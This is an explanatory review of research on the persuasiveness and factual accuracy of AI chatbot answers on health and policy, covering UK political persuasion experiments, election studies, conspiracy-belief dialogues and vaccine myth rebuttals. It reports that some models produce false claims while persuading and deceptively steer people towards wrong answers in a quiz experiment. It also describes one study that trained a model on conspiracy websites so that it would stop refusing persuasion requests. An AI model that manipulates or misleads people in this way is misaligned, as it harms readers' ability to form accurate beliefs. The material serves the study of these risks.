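# Persuasiveness and factual accuracy in AI chatbot answers on health and policy

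## What persuasiveness and accuracy mean and how they are measured

The persuasiveness of a chatbot's answer is its ability to change what a reader believes or intends to do. Its factual accuracy is the share of its checkable claims that are correct. An answer can have either quality without the other. Findings on whether the two go together in chatbot answers on health and public policy depend a good deal on how researchers measure each of them.

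Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In post-training, which follows the general training, developers adjust how the model answers, often using a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. Both stages make correct statements more likely, but neither adds a step that checks finished sentences against the facts. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues. This helps, but the answer is still a probable continuation of the text and may misstate the page it draws on.

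*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and that a quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. Estimates of civic use depend on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots for something, but only 8% were using them for information on the 2026 midterm elections. Verasight asked about politics more broadly in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), and 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about it, which leaves more than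 four in ten who at least sometimes do. In the same survey, 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw or heard. Across 48 countries and territories, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, the University of Oxford reported in 2026.

### Belief change and readers' ratings

The more direct way to measure persuasiveness is an experiment. Researchers assign people at random either to see an answer (or hold a conversation) or to join a comparison group that does not, and then ask everyone the same question. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages:

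persuasive effect = average belief after the answer − average belief in the comparison group

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on human participants, describes a test of propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Of those who read an article, 43.5% agreed with its thesis, but so did 24.4% of those who had read nothing, so reading an article raised agreement by about 19 percentage points.

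The size of the measured effect depends on what researchers have the comparison group do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either discussing the topic with a model for at least five turns or reading a set of information cards. The cards, like the model, favoured one side. The studies therefore measured how much more a conversation changed beliefs than one-sided reading did, which is a stricter test than a comparison with people who read nothing. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to commit themselves, first in principle and then with money, because a change in stated belief may not change a decision. Researchers also choose when to measure the effect.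 Most experiments measure it within minutes of the conversation, and few researchers contact participants again weeks later.

A cheaper method is to ask readers whether the answer was convincing, well argued and trustworthy, and whether the writer seemed expert. These ratings measure perceived credibility and perceived persuasiveness. Noels and colleagues class them as proxies, which may correlate with persuasion but do not show that anyone changed their mind.

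Ratings of a message can differ from the belief change it produces for several reasons. A reader who already agrees with the message may rate it highly but have no room to agree more. Another may admire the argument and keep their old opinion. Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the text. In one experiment in the survey, readers who learned that advice came from an AI thought its source less competent but were no less willing to follow it. The ratings alone would have suggested that the label weakened the advice. General attitudes are an even poorer guide to persuasion. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information hardly ever or only some of the time, yet 95% of the health users whom Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed called the information at least somewhat helpful. The polls put different questions to different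 groups, and neither measured how far a particular answer changes a particular reader's beliefs. When ratings and belief change disagree, belief change is the better evidence of persuasion.

### How far the result depends on the method

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, so researchers increasingly replace human participants with models. One model tries to persuade, a second plays the reader, and sometimes a third judges the attempt. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, examined whether such tests give consistent results. They adapted nine published tests to a common set-up, ran them on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. The tasks ranged from arguing for an opinion on a social issue to persuading a simulated target to hand over money.

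The nine tests ranked the models very differently. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means two tests ordered the models identically and 0 means the orders were unrelated. Correcting for random error raised the average only to 0.29, so random error explains little of this disagreement. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 was first on two and last on another. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most tests, but among the five most capable models the average correlation was zero.

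A persuasion score mixes a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. In one of the nine tests, the model must write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer, and the score is how often the simulated reader then gives that answer. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs, and the test counted these as failures to persuade. In the paragraphs that did support the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. Counting corrections as failures lowers the scores of models that keep to the facts, so the scoring rule itself can make persuasiveness and accuracy appear to conflict.

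Dementaviciute and colleagues could compare their model judge with human judges on only one of their tests, in which the judge picks the more persuasive of two written justifications. The model agreed with human verdicts in 77% of 211 cases, which is respectable support for using it to rate persuasiveness. Predicting whether a text will change people's beliefs is harder. Noels and colleagues cite work in which models' persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with shifts in people's attitudes. They also describe an experiment in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would markedly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants who used them behaved no differently from those who used an unpersonalised chatbot. Rankings from simulated readers can help researchers choose what to test on people, but they are weak evidence of what people will believe.

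Akbulut and colleagues found that effects on human participants differed between health, finance and public policy, and between countries, so results from one setting may not apply to another. They also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, so counting these tactics in a transcript is no substitute for measuring the effect on readers.

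### What counts as accurate

Checkers score an answer's accuracy by splitting it into separate claims, setting aside those that evidence cannot settle, and rating the rest. If 8 of 10 fact-checkable claims are correct, accuracy is 80%. A conversation with 40 correct claims out of 50 also scores 80%, but it gives the reader ten false statements instead of two. It therefore helps to report information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, alongside accuracy. The accuracy percentage also counts every claim equally, so an answer with nine correct remarks about a medicine and one wrong dose is 90% accurate, even though the wrong dose could kill someone.

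In health, the usual standard for accuracy is expert consensus, as recorded in clinical guidelines and systematic reviews, or the judgement of a panel of doctors where no guideline fits the case. This standard changes over time. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for adults in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022 it left the decision to the individual and advised people aged 60 and over not to start taking aspirin for that purpose. A chatbot that repeats the 2016 advice is now wrong, even though a lot of its training text contains that advice. Where experts disagree, an accurate answer describes the disagreement, because a confident answer on either side would overstate what is known.

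Policy questions mix facts with values, and only the factual part of an answer can be checked for accuracy. For example, it is a matter of record that Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991. Whether such taxes reduce emissions, and by how much, is harder to establish but is also a question of evidence. Whether it is fair to make rural drivers pay more is a value judgement, which fact-checkers cannot mark true or false. Coming to support the tax is therefore neither correct nor incorrect in itself. Experiments on policy persuasion mostly measure support for a position, so they can show that a chatbot changed people's views but not whether it left them better informed, unless researchers also ask participants about the facts.

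An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a chatbot lists real reports of illness after a vaccination but leaves out how many millions of doses people received, how often unvaccinated people get the same illness, and what the disease itself does. Every claim is true, so the answer scores 100% for accuracy, but the reader concludes that the vaccine is dangerous. Advocacy normally involves this kind of selection. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues told their model to argue for one side but not to invent misinformation. Checking claims one at a time cannot catch omissions. Graders can catch them by listing beforehand what a fair answer must include, then marking what is missing as well as what is false.

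A study with thousands of conversations can yield more claims than human checkers could ever read, so researchers often hand the checking to a model with web access. The method needs validation. People who do not know the model's verdicts, or which version of the chatbot wrote the text, rate a random sample of the same claims, and the researchers compare the results. Raw agreement can flatter the checker. If 90% of claims are true, a program that stamps everything "true" agrees with the humans nine times in ten and catches no errors whatever. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa:

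kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A program that approves everything scores zero. Human checkers also disagree among themselves, so the benchmark for the model is how much they agree with each other.

A checker with a good average score can still make errors that favour one kind of text. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which model judges chose a known falsehood over the truth when it was presented with enough confidence and rhetorical flair. A checker with that weakness would be most lenient towards the most persuasive answers, and would hide the loss of accuracy that a study of persuasion is meant to detect. Validation should therefore report agreement separately for persuasive and neutral answers. Audits of chatbots' health and policy answers need the same caution whenever a model does the marking.

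### Three questions and a thousand readers

With the measures in place, three questions that people often confuse come apart, and each needs a different kind of study.

- **Are more convincing answers more accurate on average?** To find out, researchers collect many answers, measure both qualities and see whether they rise together. A positive result would not show that accuracy does the convincing. On most of the tests of honest argument that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, generally more capable models persuaded better, and if such models also know more, the two qualities will rise together for that reason alone.
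- **Does pushing a model to persuade change its accuracy?** Here the comparison is between versions of one model, with and without persuasive training or instructions, on the same topics. A UK study of 76,977 people made comparisons of this sort.
- **Does true content persuade people more than false content?** Researchers assign the persuader at random to argue for the true side or the false side. The difference in success is the truth advantage.

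Even if true claims persuade better than false ones, a developer's efforts to make a chatbot more persuasive might still add errors to its answers.

In a hypothetical case, a thousand people each ask a chatbot one factual question they have no opinion on yet. Each answer is either right or wrong, and accuracy here is the share of answers that are right.

| Case | Accuracy | Accept a right answer | Accept a wrong answer | Led right | Led wrong |
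|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion ignores truth | 80% | 60% | 60% | 480 | 120 |
| Readers favour true answers | 80% | 70% | 20% | 560 | 40 |
| More persuasive, less accurate | 70% | 80% | 80% | 560 | 240 |

In the top row, 800 people receive a right answer and 200 receive a wrong one. In each group 60% accept the answer, so 480 people accept a right answer and 120 accept a wrong one. The middle row keeps the same chatbot accuracy but gives readers a truth advantage of 50 percentage points, and the number misled falls from 120 to 40. In both rows 600 people accept what they read, so an experiment that counted only how many people the chatbot persuaded would find no difference between the rows.

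The chatbot in the bottom row leads 560 people to a correct belief, the same number as in the middle row, but it leads six times as many to a false one. Compared with the top row, it leads 80 more people to a correct belief and 120 more to a false one. Greater persuasiveness alone would have led 640 people to a correct belief and 160 to a false one, but the ten-point fall in accuracy moves 80 people from the first group to the second. How bad this trade-off is depends on the subject. Wrongly believing that chest pain can wait until Monday may be fatal, while being wrong about when a tax came into force may do no harm.

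## The case that making a model more persuasive makes it less accurate

Developers can make a chatbot more persuasive by changing its instructions or training it further, but both can also make its answers less accurate. The best evidence comes from the large UK study mentioned above, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025). The researchers had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions, measured how far people changed their minds, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same issue, Argyle points out that democratic persuasion works as it should only when people can consider reliable information about many positions.

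### How the UK experiments worked

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some joined more than one of the study's three experiments, so the headline figure of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a model, while a control group had no persuasive conversation, and everyone rated the statements again. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

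The issues included healthcare, education, immigration, taxation and national security, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most capable models available in May 2025.

Every model was instructed to argue for a particular position and was randomly given one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Three others had it tell stories, point out that other people held the position, or borrow the rhetoric of debates in Parliament. In "moral reframing" it tied the position to the participant's own values, and in "deep canvassing" it drew out the participant's views at length before arguing. The last prompt described all of these strategies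 and let the model choose among them.

The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the second, they left the chatbot itself unchanged and trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

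To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the fact-checkable claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that fairly lenient standard, 81% of the claims were accurate.

### More claims, more persuasion and more errors

The information prompt persuaded people most, moving opinion by 10.60 percentage points on average, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The strategies from psychology were less persuasive, and both moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal details about the participant added only 0.43 points.

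Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the information prompt's success to its high information density. Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, about 0.30 points per additional claim. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained. Participants' own ratings of how much they had learned gave much the same results, so the pattern does not depend on how GPT-4o counted claims.

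The association is strong, but it does not prove that including more claims makes an answer more persuasive. A prompt that asks for facts may also make an answer longer, more specific or more confident in tone. The estimated correlation between density and persuasion is 0.77, but it is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts to compare.

Accuracy fell when the models made more claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. This means it made more than nine false claims per conversation instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Because the prompts were randomly assigned, the information prompt must have caused these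 drops.

Selecting replies with the reward model had a smaller effect in the same direction. On Meta's open Llama models, it added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered accuracy by 2.22 points. On commercial models it raised persuasion by only 0.63 points, possibly because their draft replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

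The largest drop in accuracy came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate (76% versus 89%). The two versions are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, though its details are not public. Newer models were not generally more accurate, either. GPT-4.5 was 13 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, a far smaller model released more than two years earlier.

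To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined everything that worked, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, given the chatbot, prompt, training and personalisation. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The preprint that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) posted in July under the same title gives slightly different figures for the claims in these conversations. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate gives the approximate number of false claims a participant read:

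| Conversations | Claims | Inaccurate | False claims | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Most persuasive (preprint) | 22.1 | 29.7% | 6.6 | 15.5 |
| Most persuasive (published) | 22.5 | 30.0% | 6.8 | 15.8 |

The only other notable change is to the figure for people who initially disagreed with the model's position. The most persuasive conversations moved them by 26.5 points in the preprint and 26.1 in the published paper.

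According to the published figures, participants in the most persuasive conversations read more than three times as many accurate claims as the average participant, and more than seven times as many false ones. About 6 of the 17 extra claims were false, an error rate of 35%, more than double the average. The most persuasive conversations also involved a different mix of models, so they were not simply average conversations with more claims added. Still, the figures are what one would expect if models state their most reliable facts first and make more mistakes as they go on.

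### Do the false claims do the persuading?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, for instance because a model can invent exactly the statistic its argument needs. Or the false claims may add little, and appear only because a model that has to produce many claims gets some of them wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, leans towards the second explanation. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, says "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

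Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. The persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fabrication therefore did not help, but the model made only slightly more false claims, so the result is weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot that lied freely could be.

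A second test used all the experimental conditions. If false claims persuade better than true ones, conditions with more false claims should show larger effects than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers ran this analysis four times, on different parts of the data, and never found this pattern. In two of the four, more false claims went with significantly less persuasion. In the third experiment, for example, each true claim moved opinion by an estimated 0.31 points, and each false claim by about 0.30 points less, or almost nothing.

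That estimate needs some caution because it compares whole conditions, and the researchers did not randomly make individual claims true or false. The largest penalty for false claims, 3.45 points each, comes from the part of the study that included the smallest models. Those models were both less accurate and less persuasive, probably because they were less capable overall. Experiments that assign a model to argue the true or the false side of a question avoid this problem.

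Grok-3 is an exception to the rule that making more claims makes a model more persuasive. With prompts other than the information prompt, it made about ten more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and its accuracy was 16 points lower. Yet it was only 0.49 points more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance, and participants did not feel that they had learned more from it. With the information prompt, it made about 24 more claims than GPT-4o and its accuracy fell much further behind, without a significant gain in persuasion. Perhaps people stop taking in claims after a certain number, or perhaps they noticed that some of Grok-3's claims were dubious.

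A model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the Llama models by 4.89 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among models with the same post-training, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.8 points more persuasion and 5 points more accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to come from particular methods, such as demanding many facts or selecting replies for their predicted effect, rather than from persuasiveness itself.

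False claims can do harm even if they are only a by-product. A participant who reads 22 claims, 7 of them false, may remember the false ones as well as the true ones. If false claims contribute little to persuasion, a developer could remove them without making the chatbot much less persuasive. But if people were persuaded because of the false claims, making the chatbot accurate would make it noticeably worse at changing minds.

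### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reported similar experiments in Nature at the same time. Rand and Lin worked on both papers, so the two teams are not independent. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and Scientific American reports about 1,500 for Canada and 2,100 for Poland. Another 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

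In the US, the conversations moved candidate preference by only about two or three points on a 0-to-100 scale. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* still describes the effects as larger than those typical of traditional video advertisements. The shifts were bigger in Canada and Poland, and largest on the Massachusetts measure, on which fewer people probably held firm views.

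Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The table gives the increase in support for each candidate, compared with participants whose model had argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate the model argued for | Increase in intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
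| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These increases compare groups that heard opposite arguments, so they are larger than the change a single conversation made. Measured before and after the conversation, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points with the model arguing for her, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points with the model arguing for him.

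In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some models not to use facts or evidence. Scientific American reports that models were less persuasive without evidence, but the results for intended votes are less consistent. The model that argued for Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by only 2.5 when it could not. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the instruction made no significant difference. A real effect may have gone undetected, since many people can warm to a candidate without changing their intended vote.

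The models mostly kept to the facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made considerably more inaccurate claims, especially the one arguing for Trump. Rand told 404 Media, in *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, that this probably reflects the models' training on internet text, which may contain more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that Nature published with the paper, Vargiu and Nai worry that AI persuasion can exploit these imbalances even when the models are told to be truthful.

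If false claims were more persuasive, the right-leaning candidates should have gained more from their models. They gained less than their rivals in the US and Poland, and slightly more in Canada. One referee of the paper, published in Nature as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, noted that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success in the US data, and wanted to see an experiment that deliberately added or removed false claims. The referee also objected that the evidence on strategies was only correlational. The version under review covered only the US election and the ballot measure. The published paper adds the Canadian and Polish experiments, which assigned strategies at random and so answer part of that objection.

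### Newer models and other kinds of training

The models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, with 19,145 people on two US issues: a higher minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Its first experiment, in August 2025, used the exact information prompt from the UK study in half of the models' conversations and a plain instruction to persuade in the other half.

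This time the information prompt had no overall advantage. On immigration it raised support for the model's position by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt, and on the minimum wage by 13.9 compared with 13.3. The average hides a difference between models:

| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 16.4 |
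| Grok 4 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 17.1 |

Only the drop for GPT-4.1 is clearly larger than chance would explain. After including their second experiment, from November 2025, Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and substantially weakens GPT. This is surprising because OpenAI's models gained most from the same prompt in the UK study. One possible explanation is that newer models already argue with facts when given only a plain instruction, so asking for more facts adds little or makes the answer tedious.

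On immigration, the new models were more persuasive than a campaign-style video with a human speaker, raising support by 20.3 points on average compared with the video's 13.5. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues and counted whether people supported a policy at all, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues covered hundreds of issues and measured support on a scale. Even so, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that how asking for facts affects persuasion depends on the model. They do not settle whether newer models lose accuracy when a prompt demands many facts.

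The effects of training also vary between studies. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small Llama model in three stages and tested its texts on 835 people in the US. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one.

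Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion by 73% over the model that had only the conspiracy training, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing. The UK study found nearly the opposite, since imitating persuasive examples did not help but using a reward model to choose between replies did. The set-ups differ enough to explain this. The preference pairs came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The UK reward model had data on tens of thousands of real conversations and chose among new replies at every turn.

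Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they used written texts instead of conversations. The texts GPT-4 wrote changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, even though GPT-4 had been told to persuade and had personal details about each reader. This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments and suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up. The study also found that fairly cheap training can make a small model more persuasive, but it measured attitudes and not accuracy, so it doesn't show how such training affects the model's accuracy.

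### How far the UK results apply

Paid participants may listen more patiently than people who open a chatbot for their own reasons. AISI accepts that it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy conversations about politics outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that weighting their sample to match the UK population in age, sex and education gave practically the same results. They also cite earlier research in which effects on paid online participants closely tracked effects on nationally representative samples. Even if their estimates of the persuasive effects are too high, the comparison between prompts may hold. The accuracy findings depend even less on who took part, because the models made the claims.

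A more serious limitation is that all the models in the UK study had instructions to persuade, including in the conversations behind the average accuracy of 84%. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a carbon tax gives it no such instruction. The information prompt also asked for both persuasion and a large number of facts. A chatbot without instructions to persuade might make just as many mistakes if it had to supply 25 facts in a short conversation. In that case, the number of facts would cause the errors, and persuasion would matter because it gives people a reason to ask for so many.

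The two versions of GPT-4o are the best answer to this objection. In that comparison, the researchers gave both versions the same instructions to persuade and trained neither for persuasion, yet the newer one was more persuasive and much less accurate. A developer's ordinary post-training can apparently change both persuasiveness and accuracy at once. The UK study did not test whether it would do so in answers to neutral questions.

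A language model carried out the fact-check, which is another reason to doubt it. Two professional fact-checkers scored 198 of the same messages, and their average scores correlated strongly with the model's, at 0.84. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check does not show that the model was equally reliable on GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the most fact-heavy conversations. Scoring errors could bias the result in either direction. If the model rated confident falsehoods as accurate, like the model judges that Noels and colleagues describe, it would have understated the loss of accuracy. It might also have marked down precise figures that it could not find online, which would make fact-heavy answers look less accurate than they were because they contain more of these figures.

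The results come from research on political persuasion, so applying them to medical advice is an inference. Healthcare was one of the issue areas, but participants rated their support for policies, not their beliefs about symptoms or treatments. Models might make fewer errors on medical questions because they can draw on a large and well-organised literature, but those errors might be more dangerous because a person may act on the answer the same day.

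How worrying the error rates are depends partly on what people would otherwise read or hear. Another of Nature's referees found the US results "mildly reassuring" in one respect, because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, unlike some television commentators, social media posts and relatives. Most claims were accurate even in the most persuasive conversations of the UK study. Someone would have to check campaign advertisements and political commentary by the same method to know whether 30% false claims is worse than what voters already hear.

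## The case that true claims persuade better than false ones

The UK experiments suggest that false claims add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. A more optimistic view is that true claims add to it, so a chatbot arguing for something true will persuade more people than one arguing for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* before testing it. On this view, people are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. True claims have more and better evidence behind them, so now that a chatbot can produce arguments at almost no cost, the side with the better arguments should win.

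This reasoning assumes that models change minds mainly by supplying evidence, that they can find evidence more easily for true claims, and that readers respond less to evidence a model has made up. Research supports the first two assumptions well, but the third much less.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This case draws mainly on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). According to influential psychological theories, conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had used evidence that was too weak, or too general to answer a particular believer's reasons. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons.

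The researchers recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over several exchanges. Belief fell by 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end near 64. The fall lasted at least two months. The summary accompanying the paper's correction archive, a later set of data files, says the conversations also weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories and changed what participants intended to do.

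A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a briefing on the study. In the UK study, only 81% of claims passed. The two studies checked claims differently, so their figures are only loosely comparable. GPT-4 Turbo also had the easier task, because it argued for the well-documented side of disputes people have written about for years, whereas the UK models had to defend whatever policy position the researchers gave them.

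The same team then investigated why the conversations work. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 participants, they compared eight versions of the conversation, and belief fell in most of them. ADL's *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, which covers a later experiment, attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the model's replies. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) considered whether people listen because they regard a machine as a special kind of messenger. In their experiment with 955 participants, the conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that the method also works on theories about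 events that are still unfolding. Such theories are a harder test of an explanation based on evidence, because there may be little evidence to give so soon after an event.

### Rebuttals to vaccine myths

Vaccine myths should be a favorable case for the view that true claims persuade better, because there is plenty of evidence against them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths from a list compiled by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. They asked each model whether the myth was true and, in a separate prompt, asserted that experts agreed on the myth and asked the model to compile the evidence.

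Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The median accuracy score was 4.5 out of 5 with both prompts, and no answer averaged below 3. But the insistent prompt reduced the share of answers scoring at least 4.5 for clarity from 76% to 36%, and every model's answers scored at college level or above on a standard readability formula. A convinced believer, presumably the hardest reader to persuade, would therefore get a less clear answer.

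All five researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines. The experts did not know which model had written which answer, which prevents favouritism between models but not leniency towards all answers that defend vaccines. Reis and colleagues also did not test whether the answers changed hesitant readers' minds, which accuracy ratings cannot measure.

Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, compared short messages by GPT-4 and by human writers in favour of vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The messages covered 17 themes, such as side effects, convenience and what other people do. Sixty students in China rated how persuasive each message was, but the study did not check accuracy. GPT-4's messages scored significantly higher on four themes and the human ones on one, convenience, with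 no significant difference on the other twelve. With 17 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the human advantage on convenience may be due to chance.

On three themes, including scientific principles and presenting both sides, the students found baseline messages more persuasive than those from GPT-4 or the human writers. Xia and colleagues suspect that an obvious intention to persuade put readers off. But their study measured only perceived persuasiveness, whereas a trial of an HPV chatbot for parents measured actual vaccination.

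### Arguing for right and wrong answers

None of these studies could measure the truth advantage, because the models argued only for the true side. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested both sides in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

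People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. But people working alone already got 70.2% of the answers right, so Claude was often arguing for an answer that quiz takers would have given anyway. The table therefore compares each group with people who worked alone. It includes DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Liu and colleagues tested in a second experiment with some different questions. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

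| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Gain from truthful persuasion (points) | Loss from deceptive persuasion (points) | Wrong answers put right | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 12.2 | 15.1 | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 8.3 | 17.5 | 34% | 23% |

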